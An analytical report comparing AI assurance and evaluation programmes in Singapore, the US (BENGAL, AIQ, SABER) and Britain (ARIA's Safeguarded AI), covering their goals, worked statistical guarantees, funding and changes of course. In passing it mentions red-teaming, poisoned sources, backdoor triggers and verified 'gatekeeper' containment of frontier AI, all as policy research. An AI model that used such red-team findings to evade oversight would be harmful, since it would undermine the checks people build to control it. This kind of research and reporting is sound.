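
Verify AI, a testing firm not to be confused with the AI Verify toolkit, tested a chatbot that used retrieval. Such a chatbot looks up documents and gives them to the model before the model answers. When it invents something, the search may have found the wrong document or the model may have misread the right one. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers who saw only the final answers struggled to tell which had happened. A company that wants a useful test therefore has to give the tester access to the retrieval step, even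 if nobody can inspect the model.

Many testers also used a language model as a judge to mark the answers, which saves labour but adds errors. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong, a judge that catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will flag 32 + 48 = 80 answers. The measured error rate will be 8 per cent, twice the true rate, and 48 of the 80 flagged answers will be correct. Someone has to mark a sample by hand to discover this.

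According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the Foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Testing firms that sell this expertise helped produce the evidence, and one of the pilot's aims was to help their market grow. The conclusion is still plausible because it fits the problem with automated judges.

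The pilot also informed the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines with tests for hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. The Foundation has been adding these tests to Moonshot. In July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### The revised checklist and the old software

IMDA rewrote part of AI Verify, and on 29 May 2025 the Foundation released a version of the framework that covers generative as well as traditional AI. The current checklist has 106 checks, compared with 85 in the software toolkit released in April 2025, though the two may count checks differently. Most of a checklist about policies and responsibilities applies to any kind of AI, so extending it was much easier than extending the tests.

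The toolkit's tests still work only on tables and images, but the Foundation has kept maintaining them. According to the *aiverify-test-engine* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python software, version 2.0 of the toolkit's core software came out on 17 April 2025 and version 2.1 on 28 August. The package's page on DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, suggests another release around March 2026. The 2025 upgrade improved the image tests and added Veritas, a toolkit supported by the Monetary Authority of Singapore for checking fairness in financial models.

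There is little evidence that the AI Verify toolkit is widely used. DepScope counted only about 112 downloads a week in spring 2026, though this figure misses companies that copy the code from elsewhere and may include automated downloads. The AI Verify Foundation's membership more than doubled in its first year to over 120, which shows interest in AI testing but not use of the toolkit.

### Why IMDA added a second tool

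IMDA put its language-model tests in a separate program, Moonshot, although it could have extended the original toolkit. It had designed that software to accept plug-ins and in 2023 still described it as able to take on new models and tests. It also presented its language-model work under the heading "Expanding AI Verify". The Foundation now directs users to Moonshot for language-model applications and to the original toolkit for traditional AI.

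The most likely reason is that the two have little to share. Version 2.0 of the original toolkit can connect to a model through an interface, so access was not the main obstacle. The toolkit's measures are harder to adapt because they count right and wrong labels. The hiring example can be compared with a Sandbox case reported by the AI Verify Foundation. The testing firm AIDX examined a tool from the recruitment site JobStreet that uses a language model to compare a candidate's profile with a job advertisement and write personal advice. A tester could reduce each reply to "good fit" or "poor fit" and calculate true positive rates for men and women, but this would miss a model that gave both groups the same verdict while writing more discouraging advice to women.

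Existing users also had reasons to want the old tests left unchanged. A bank that checks a credit model every year needs results it can compare with last year's, and has no use for a chatbot test. The addition of Veritas suggests that IMDA still saw demand in finance.

Keeping two tools is a drawback for companies that combine both kinds of AI. A bank might use a language model to read payslips and an older model to score the loan. Moonshot can test the language model and AI Verify can test the scoring model, but both tools could miss an error that occurs when the language model misreads a payslip and passes the result to the scoring model. The pilot's finding about extra points of failure applies to this kind of connection.

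### What having no end date changed

Moonshot appeared 18 months after ChatGPT and about a month after TrojAI's first round on language models, so Singapore was no faster than the Americans. But TrojAI had less than a year left, too little to deal properly with the weaknesses found in that round. The Foundation had time to run the pilot, learn that testing a model was not enough, and put the lessons into its guidelines and software.

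The AI Verify Foundation also had to keep its descriptions current, because its users need to know which toolkit to download. DARPA, without such users, could leave its Explainable AI page out of date.

AI Verify has no end date, so it never faces a final evaluation. GARD had numerical targets, though DARPA did not publish the results, and TrojAI had a public leaderboard. IMDA set no comparable target for AI Verify, so its officials could add tools, members and releases for years without having to show that the systems companies tested became fairer or more reliable. To find out whether they did, the Foundation could follow up with the companies that used its tests and record which faults they found, which they fixed and which appeared only after launch.

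## American programmes started for language models

Singapore added a second toolkit, for testing chatbots, to an existing project, while the American agencies issued new solicitations and held new competitions. IARPA's BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) came first, followed by DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) and then its SABER. SABER tests military vehicles and drones, so it is included here more for its date than its subject.

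### BENGAL

IARPA announced BENGAL on 25 August 2023, according to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023). It published a draft description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), in October and the solicitation on 17 November, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. IARPA classed BENGAL as a "seedling", a small early effort that may lead to a larger programme. It planned a 12-month proof of concept and an optional second 12-month phase.

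Teams were to catalogue the ways language models fail or mislead, and write software to detect them. In *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023), IARPA compared this software to a virus scanner. The draft had four topics: biased output, hallucinations (invented statements), leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or poisoned sources.

The hallucination topic is difficult because the usual remedy is to block any statement that a trusted document doesn't support, and IARPA pointed out that this also blocks sound inferences. Suppose one document records that a ship left port on Monday and another that the next port is a day's sail away. A model could infer that the ship could have arrived on Tuesday, which is useful to an analyst but appears in neither document. A tester therefore has to count both the false statements that the blocking software catches and the sound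 inferences that it lets through.

IARPA set no targets itself but required bidders to propose their own measures and targets, explain why the targets were challenging, and describe tests that an independent team could repeat. This avoided GARD's mistake of setting numerical targets years ahead, but it will be hard to compare teams that use different measures.

BENGAL's start slipped from 2024 to 2026. Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, wrote in 2024 that IARPA had chosen its performers and that the two-year effort had begun that year. By April 2026 the official page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, described "an 18-month effort beginning in 2026". It lists Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California as prime performers, and Los Alamos National Laboratory as evaluator. The programme manager has changed from Tim McKinnon to Steven Rieber.

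The current page lists only three topics. Bias is no longer one of them, although the programme's name still begins with the word. IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), the fact sheet from December 2023, gave the aim as understanding "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities", and the current page drops "biases". IARPA may have received no convincing bid on the topic, or its priorities may have changed. Either way, it cut a published goal before most of the research could have started. This is closer to rewriting the goals than to narrowing them, though the evidence is a web page and not an amended solicitation.

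### From a test score to a guarantee

DARPA issued the solicitation *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) on 4 June 2024. DARPA planned two 18-month phases starting on 15 January 2025, with Patrick Shafto as programme manager. The aim was "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI".

An ordinary test already supports a modest guarantee. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tester drew the questions at random from a large pool. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

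accuracy on the whole pool ≥ 0.90 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.86

A guarantee based on test questions also covers untested questions, but only if they come from the same pool. On the page for its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme, DARPA objects that evaluators give AI systems quizzes designed for people, and that a model may answer differently when someone merely rewords a question. It hypothesises that mathematics can extend the guarantee from tested situations to untested ones.

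The solicitation sets out three levels of difficulty. The first is predicting results on specific problems. The second is predicting them for whole classes of problem, such as a type of reasoning, and for combinations of classes. The third is identifying which model or design will do best on a given class of problems. First-level predictions had to fall "within 5% of the test value", which is ambiguous because, if the true score is 0.60, it could allow an error of 0.03 or of 0.05.

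DARPA also warned that a bad measure can make progress look unpredictable. Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers and gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten digits right in about 11 per cent of sums. At 95 per cent per digit, that rises to about 60 per cent. A tester who counts only perfect sums will see a sudden leap, even though the skill improved gradually.

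One group of contractors develops the theory and another tests it on real models, and no organisation can win a contract for both. Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract for testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates SRI's award to 15 May 2025, four months after the planned start. If that date is typical of the awards, the first phase ends in mid-November 2026 and the programme in May 2028.

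### What one project would have to prove

One tool DARPA suggested was Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast one quantity can change as another changes. The solicitation credits the idea to a personal communication from Carey Priebe of Johns Hopkins University. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses it to predict a model's benchmark score from a handful of answers. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), which draws on the same groundwork, acknowledges an AIQ award, so AIQ is funding this line of research, though perhaps not every paper.

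The method compares a new model with models that already have full scores:

1. Ask the new model a few of the benchmark's questions, and look up the other models' stored answers to the same questions.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure how far apart each pair of models is.
3. Place the models on a map with few dimensions, so that models with similar answers are close together.
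4. Predict the new model's score from the scores of its neighbours on the map.

For the simplest version, which copies the nearest neighbour's score, Helm and colleagues show that

error ≤ γ(2*c* + *d*)

Here *d* is the measured distance to the nearest neighbour, *c* is the largest error in any model's position, and γ is the Lipschitz limit, the most the score can change per unit of distance. If γ is 0.5, *c* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.05, the prediction is off by at most 0.045, which narrowly meets DARPA's 5% target if that means 0.05. If γ is 2 and the other values stay the same, the error could be as large as 0.18.

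A guarantee therefore requires accurate positions and a scored model close to the new one. In theory, accurate positions take a number of repeated answers that grows faster than the cube of the number of models. That would be impractical, but one answer is enough if each model always gives the same reply to the same question. The collection must also be large and varied so that it includes a scored model close to the new one.

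γ is the real obstacle. The proof needs only that some limit exists, whereas a buyer needs to know its value. Researchers can calculate the steepest change among the models they have, but the next model might be steeper. It could write nearly the same answers as its neighbour to the sampled questions and much worse ones to the rest. Helm and colleagues accept that with a small sample the assumption holds only "in a probabilistic sense". Their main theorem is also about what happens with enough models, questions and repeats, and doesn't specify how many are enough for a particular benchmark.

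They tested the method on four benchmarks, hiding each model's whole family from the map. The table gives the average error in points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Guessing the average of other models | Marking 16 answers | Map, 16 answers | Marking 64 answers | Map, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical exam | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
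| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The map usually beat simple marking, and its advantage was largest when there were few answers. But in mathematics, with 64 answers, it did much worse than simply marking them. One likely reason is that a right and a wrong solution can share almost every word and so look similar on the map. In translation, models score so alike that a tester who never questions the new model is off by less than 5 points on average, which shows a weakness in DARPA's target. All of these results are average errors on past models, so they are evidence that the method works but not yet a guarantee.

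The method also required every model to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing similar questions in place of identical ones.

Other researchers have calculated an actual guarantee, but it is loose. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on how badly a language model could predict new text like the text it was trained on. In the paper's example, a model whose measured error makes it about as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens could, at worst, be as uncertain as a choice among about 45. Blind guessing would mean 50,000. The bound applies to a slightly altered, compressed copy of the model, and calculating it requires the training data as well as the weights. It gets tighter as models grow, which is encouraging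 after Assured Autonomy, where larger networks made proofs infeasible. But it covers only how well a model predicts text, not whether, for example, its medical advice is sound.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the paper's senior researchers, also shares a $1.8 million DARPA award with two computer scientists at Maryland. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes the goal as a "certifiable safety net" for high-stakes uses, starting with consistent answers to reworded prompts. The project's aims match AIQ's, but the page doesn't name the programme.

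### SABER and military AI in the field

DARPA published the SABER solicitation on 12 March 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Researchers had mostly shown that AI could be deceived in laboratories, under controlled conditions. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA said that the Pentagon had no well-developed way to check whether deployed systems were vulnerable to such deception. SABER is meant to build a red team to look for these weaknesses, and a process that the armed forces can keep using.

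The programme has a single 24-month phase. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Each exercise has four experiments. The first experiment sets a baseline for the red team's effectiveness, and the red team aims to exceed it by 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the next three.

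The score, *R*, is 1 divided by a weighted average of three quantities: the share of normal performance the system keeps, and the scaled time and cost of the red team's work. Suppose the three have equal weight and start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their average is 0.6, so *R* is 1.67. If the system still keeps half its performance but time and cost both fall to 0.39, *R* rises by 40 per cent and the team meets its final goal without finding a more serious weakness. That may suit an agency that wants quick, cheap tests, but it shows that the testers improved, not that the vehicle became safer. Showing that the vehicle is safer requires fixing what the red team finds and testing again.

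About 15 months after GARD was due to close, SABER took up part of the same problem. GARD tested models, whereas SABER tests complete machines that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER*. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the 24-month programme cannot have finished yet. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise.

### Which wording will last

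GARD's targets covered only images, sound and video, but AIQ's central question isn't limited to particular types of data. Performers must use an evaluation result to "accurately predict performance on non-evaluated scenarios", a task that would apply equally to a classifier from 2016 and a system not yet built. DARPA lists kinds of model for the tests, but it named no fixed benchmark and let bidders propose the datasets.

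BENGAL's subject ties it to language models, but IARPA protected it from becoming outdated by requiring that the results "generalize across LLM text generation models and their different versions" and ruling out research that didn't. TrojAI had shown how easily a detector could overfit to one batch of models. SABER is the most specific, since it evaluates "discriminative AI", the kind that interprets sensor data, on two types of vehicle. It has less need for wording that will stay current because it runs for only two years and the machines already exist.

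The phrase most likely to become outdated is in AIQ's test plan, which calls for "open-source models such as Llama plus one of the following", followed by phi-2, Stable Diffusion and three others. Developers replace such models within months, and the final evaluation will come almost four years after DARPA wrote the list. This should do little damage, because evaluators can swap the models without changing the research question. The solicitation also treats a model as a mathematical function, a less obvious assumption that could cause bigger problems. It suits a system that takes a prompt and returns an answer, but an agent that browses, runs code and reacts to what it finds is harder to describe that way, and a theorem about single answers may not apply to it.

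### The price of starting again

| | BENGAL | AIQ | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | November 2023 | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Months after ChatGPT | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Planned length | 24 months, now 18 | 36 months | 24 months |
| Targets | Set by bidders | Predictions within 5% | Gains of 10, 20 and 40% over a baseline |
| Research began | 2026, by IARPA's current account | About May 2025 | No published date |
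| First published work | None apparent | December 2025 | None apparent |

AIQ's first published work, a workshop paper by Kitware on how to document evaluations, came 18 months after the solicitation and three years after ChatGPT. Papers with research results followed in 2026, including *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), on the reliability of language models, which lists an AIQ grant among nine sources of support. Some of this progress predates the programme. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) set out much of the theory behind the map months before DARPA made SRI's award. If the first phase ends in November 2026, DARPA will get its first formal evaluation four years after ChatGPT.

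TrojAI, which already had contracts, testers and machines, ran its first round on language models 17 months after ChatGPT's release. AIQ took 29 months just to make its award to SRI, and BENGAL took at least 37 to begin research. The comparison slightly favours TrojAI, because it was applying an existing research question to new models, while the new programmes had to work out what to study.

The best argument for starting a new programme is that GARD's formulas could not have been amended to score teams as AIQ does, on how well they predict a model's behaviour. AIQ's score doesn't depend on whether the model is good, so a chatbot that refuses everything can't earn a perfect score by refusing. The new competition also brought in different people. DARPA asked for theory teams led by mathematicians, statisticians or theoretical computer scientists, who would have had little reason to bid for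 a programme on altered road signs.

Some of the earlier teams continued into the newer programmes. SRI worked on TrojAI and ANSR before it joined AIQ, and Kitware cites its experience in DARPA's work on explainable AI. None of TrojAI's four prime contractors leads a BENGAL team, but Carnegie Mellon, which helped to test TrojAI's detectors, does. IARPA told BENGAL's bidders to avoid topics that existing government programmes covered, which was reasonable while TrojAI was studying hidden triggers. TrojAI then closed, and BENGAL's current topics include poisoned sources but not triggers planted in a model.

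The agencies have begun to use shorter, quicker arrangements. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, reports that IARPA is offering prototype agreements for five new programmes, though these apply AI to intelligence work rather than assure AI systems. AI Forge, which DARPA and IARPA sponsor with other agencies, gives university teams 12 months, according to GovSignals. Shorter projects reduce the risk that goals will become outdated, but they require more competitions. The wait before BENGAL's research began was longer than the research is due to take. IARPA designed BENGAL to lead to larger programmes through separate solicitations, so if it succeeds, there will be another wait before those programmes begin.

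## Safeguarded AI, a British programme that cancelled its own machine-learning strand

The British agency behind Safeguarded AI designed the programme after ChatGPT's release, as DARPA did with AIQ and IARPA with BENGAL. Its plan relied on the most capable models, known as frontier AI, continuing to improve, but they overtook the programme by improving faster than its director had expected.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund research that could lead to breakthroughs, backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was the programme's first director, ARIA's equivalent of a DARPA programme manager. He published his plan, or "programme thesis", in February 2024.

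### The thesis of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testing could never justify enough confidence in a powerful model. Evaluators can ask only a finite list of questions, and skilled people trying to provoke bad behaviour can't try everything. If they find a fault, they know there is a problem, but if they find none, they have learned little about what other users might trigger. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that held for every plausible situation:

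P(harm, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*, for every *C* in *I*

Here *I* is the set of all starting conditions that the system might plausibly meet, and *p* is the accepted risk.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and co-authors, names the three things such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

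Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI would help experts write the world model and the specification, train the controller that runs the system, and search for the proof. People wouldn't have to trust the AI's proof, because a small program that experts had verified would check it, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

He divided the programme into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The tooling strand was meant to show that people could specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand was meant to show that AI could be trained to meet such a specification at a competitive cost. The applications strand was meant to put a system into real use and show that businesses would choose it over ordinary AI.

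### Balancing a power grid

Dalrymple listed balancing an electricity grid as one possible early demonstration. The example below follows the same steps a real grid would require, but with invented figures and only one variable instead of a great many.

A grid's frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Let *x* be its distance from the normal value, in hertz. An AI controller corrects *x* by charging and discharging batteries.

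1. The world model is *x*′ = *r*(*x*) + *w*. Here *x*′ is the deviation one step later, *r*(*x*) is what remains of the old deviation after the controller has acted, and *w* is a random disturbance, such as people switching on kettles. It follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. The specification is that, if the grid starts at *x* = 0, the chance of a deviation of 0.5 or more within 100 steps must be below 1 in 10,000.
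3. The AI trains a neural network as the controller. A verification tool shows that the network always removes at least half of the deviation without overshooting, so |*r*(*x*)| ≤ |*x*|/2 for every *x* inside the limit.
4. The AI proposes a danger score, *V*(*x*), which is 0 at the normal frequency, never negative, and at least 1 once the deviation reaches 0.5.

If the danger score rises by no more than *c* per step on average, wherever the grid is inside the limit, then by a standard theorem about random processes

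P(reaching the limit within *T* steps) ≤ *V*(start) + *cT*

Suppose the AI first tries *V* = (*x*/0.5)² = 4*x*². After one step, its expected value is at most 4(*x*²/4 + 0.01²) = *x*² + 0.0004, so *c* is 0.0004. Over 100 steps, the theorem gives an upper limit of 4 per cent on the risk, which is too high to meet the specification. The controller may be good, but this score is too crude to show it. If the AI tries the fourth power instead, *V* = (*x*/0.5)⁴, a similar calculation gives a *c* of about 0.00000058. The limit on the risk falls to 0.0058 per cent, or roughly 1 in 17,000, and the controller passes.

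The proof certificate consists of the danger score and the evidence for each inequality. The checking program can confirm the inequalities without any record of how the AI came up with the fourth power.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If a large power station fails suddenly, the disturbance is far bigger than the bell curve allows, and the guarantee no longer applies. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models, and monitors to check during operation whether the data still fitted them. He also suggested a backup controller. Before each action, software would verify that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the software couldn't confirm this in time, the backup would take over. Cofer's taxiing aircraft had a similar fallback, but its monitors checked the plane's position and didn't have to prove anything about the next move.

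The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple's example counted a harm only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. The rule is sensible for a system added to something that already works. But if an AI replaces the people who balance a grid, doing nothing leads to a blackout, so the rule would excuse almost any harm the AI caused. The engineers would have to compare the AI with the existing control system instead, and a proof checker can't detect that the specification uses the wrong comparison.

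### The £18 million call

ARIA funded theorists first, then small studies of possible applications, and finally the machine-learning strand. It wanted one organisation to handle that strand's four tasks: helping experts build world models, reasoning reliably from those models, verifying that actions are safe, and training controllers that have a backup.

The competition had two stages. In the first, which opened in April 2025, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" in the second stage. It opened that stage on 25 June with a call for a single award of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Anyone could apply until 1 October, including teams without first-stage funding.

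ARIA treated the winner's structure as seriously as its research. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, and companies and universities could take part only by setting up or joining a separate one. Applicants could spend up to ten pages on their technical plans and up to 40 on matters such as the board's powers and computer security. They also had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them. ARIA was this strict because it thought the results could do serious harm if they leaked, since a method for making AI reliably meet any specification also works for a harmful one.

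ARIA had also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general AI progress and "assuming no slowdown". ARIA later ended the competition over the same question.

ARIA then stopped the selection and explained why in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. The interview doesn't date the decision, but Dalrymple recalled making it "so close to applications closing", which suggests that it came around the 1 October deadline. He had told ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would more likely than not select nobody. The officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

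Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected many of the capabilities the new organisation would develop to "come online soon by default". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and he cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests models, as evidence of the same trend.

### The thesis of 2026

Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, later replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical advisor. She published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million went to the tooling strand. This strand is now meant to give large numbers of AI agents an open-source toolkit for producing software, models and control systems with machine-checked proofs. ARIA had not changed the existing tooling contracts, and 15 of the 22 theory projects listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page were still active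 in August 2026. The programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann gives two reasons for rewriting the plan. One is the faster progress that Dalrymple had described. The other is that timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper has become less likely.

The second reason undermines the most ambitious part of the 2024 thesis. Dalrymple had used a simple game-theory model in which rival developers choose between racing to build unrestricted AI and agreeing to use powerful AI only with proofs of safety. He thought they might all keep such an agreement if the safe route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would be worth along the way. The programme's demonstrations were supposed to persuade them that the safe route would meet both conditions. Ammann has dropped that plan and wants the programme to make society more resilient instead,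 for example by making software harder to attack.

The two reasons are probably connected, since a developer gives up more by waiting when unrestricted AI is improving quickly. But they justify different changes. Faster progress is a reason to stop paying for the machine learning and keep the goal. ARIA presented the decision this way in November 2025, when it said that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. The reduced prospect of an agreement, which had not come up in the interview, is a reason to change the goal itself.

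Safeguarded AI is the clearest example among these programmes of one that rewrote its goals. Its director published new aims halfway through, explained them, and recorded in an appendix which strand she had cancelled. By contrast, most of the evidence that GARD changed comes from a few lines of acknowledgements in research papers.

### What happened to the applications

In the original plan, small teams would study customers' needs in areas such as energy and supply chains. In July 2026 ARIA would choose two to four of these areas, and the teams would deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

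ARIA cancelled that second stage. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a small number that have made exceptional progress may get extensions. In one project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The cancelled stage would have built on this kind of preparation, though HASH's team is still working with industrial partners.

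ARIA's further reason for this change was that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The plan in the June 2025 call had been to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and release only narrow applications with guarantees. That reduces the danger from powerful models only if most people can't get them any other way. Once they can, a safely controlled grid is still useful, but it no longer shows how to contain dangerous AI.

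The replacement was a £20 million call for cybersecurity work, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which ARIA published on 20 May. Blue teams write software and prove that it has certain security properties, and an independent red team tries to break it. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations and water systems.

Security software suits this method because it largely avoids the problem of modelling the world. ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send data to a computer can do only what the code and hardware allow, which engineers can in principle describe in full. They can't do the same for a grid, which also depends on the weather and its customers. The argument doesn't cover attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or corrupt a supplier's software. ARIA uses an estimate that only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost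 of cyberattacks comes from the kind that proofs could prevent.

Verification has so far been difficult because it takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a team of three working for 15 months would verify about 1,300 lines. ARIA is betting that AI will make the work many times faster. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages in which a computer can check such proofs.

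ARIA also changed how it sets targets. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the red team's attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The programme's announcement, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, explains that this lets the programme adjust its goals to what is possible. Unlike GARD's teams, ARIA's can't be stuck with an outdated target for more than two months, although results from different cycles will be as hard to compare as those from TrojAI's rounds.

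ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September 2026, so results from the red team's attacks are not yet available. It has announced eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It had planned for three to six blue teams and one red team. If seven of the eight are blue teams, £20 million is enough only if nearly all of them received the smallest award ARIA had planned, about £2.5 million. ARIA may have reduced the awards or added money. The red team would also have to attack seven systems in one week of each cycle, though it can watch the blue teams work beforehand.

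ARIA is still accepting proposals from blue teams, and the current batch closes on 31 October 2026. A team told on 30 November that it has won will have at most a year before the projects end in November 2027.

### The case for stopping, and its costs

ARIA had good reasons to stop. The new organisation would have started in early 2026 and had to recruit staff, find offices and secure its computers, leaving well under two years for research. If companies were about to sell much of what it was building, £18 million would have bought little. ARIA had not awarded the money, so it broke no contract. And if Dalrymple was right that nobody was likely to win, the remaining interviews and reviews would probably have led to no award.

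Most of the burden fell on the applicants. ARIA paid the first-stage teams, but others were unpaid while they prepared proposals of 30 to 50 pages, looked for £3.6 million in pledges and, ideally, obtained written commitments from future staff. Most of this work must have been done by the time ARIA stopped. The April warning that nobody might win is a partial defence, but applicants would have taken it to mean that their proposals might not be good enough, not that ARIA might lose interest in the task.

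ARIA could perhaps have decided earlier. Dalrymple based his judgement on 12 months of surprisingly capable models, and about seven of those months had passed when ARIA opened the June call. But a trend takes time to recognise, and he said he was reacting to four or five models rather than one. ARIA does not appear to have published how many teams applied, or whether it compensated those it hadn't funded.

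His forecast was probably sound for some of the four tasks. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve models' programming and mathematical reasoning, which helps with writing world models and finding proofs. The benchmark results support this, at least for software. It is much less clear that a company would train power-grid controllers with proofs of safety, since the market is small and few buyers demand such proofs. ARIA could have kept a smaller award for that task, but the change of focus to cybersecurity made it less urgent. Ammann expects to return to energy and transport as the tools mature.

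Relying on companies also exposes the programme to decisions it doesn't control. A developer can raise its prices, restrict a model that is good at finding security flaws, or put its effort into something else. ARIA hopes companies will use the open-source toolkit to train their models, because a proof that covers all cases is harder to fake than passing a few tests. ARIA may be right about their interests, but it did not announce an agreement with any company.

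Ammann asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", since how much it can get from AI depends on how reliable the models are. The checking program limits the danger because it will reject a false proof from any model, however untrustworthy. But a specification can itself be flawed. If a model drafts a firewall specification that allows only approved machines to connect, an attacker who takes over an approved machine gets through, and the proof is still correct. ARIA hired the red team partly to find gaps like this. People are also supposed to review the specifications, which will be harder when AI agents produce them by the thousand.

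Faster models also can't replace the independent British non-profit that ARIA had wanted, whose board would have decided which results were safe to release. The tooling strand still funds research on governing such systems, but ARIA has no comparable say over a commercial developer's releases.

No independent assessment of the decision seems to have appeared, so the public account comes almost entirely from the people who made it. They have been unusually open about their reasons, and the calls are detailed enough for outsiders to see what ARIA gave up. The machine-learning organisation was also supposed to approve the toolkit's requirements in May 2026 and take over its code in August or September 2027, and the loss of these roles has received little attention. Ammann still lists the toolkit's maintenance among her open questions, and the programme ends in December 2027.

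## How multi-year milestones are set, changed and abandoned

ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition before choosing a winner, when changing course costs least. An agency that has signed a contract needs the right to change or stop the work, and American research agencies write several such rights into their programmes. There is much less evidence on how often they use these rights and whether doing so improves the research. Most of it comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA.

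### Options, reviews and amendments

The simplest of these rights is the option, which DARPA and IARPA included in GARD and TrojAI so that they could decide later whether to pay for the next phase. Suppose the first phase costs $3 million and the rest $9 million. The project has a 40 per cent chance of producing something worth $30 million, and the first phase will show whether it can. An agency that commits the full $12 million at the start expects to break even, because 40 per cent of $30 million is $12 million. An agency that can stop after the first phase expects to gain

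0.4 × (30 − 9) − 3 = $5.4 million

The gain comes from not spending the last $9 million on the 60 per cent of projects that fail. But early reviews are sometimes wrong, and if the review also ends a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected gain falls to $3.3 million.

Performers bear part of the risk, since a university may need to hire researchers for four years with a firm promise of money for only one. ARPA-E reduces this risk by setting aside a project's full funding from a single year's budget, partly because Congress could cut the agency's next budget to zero.

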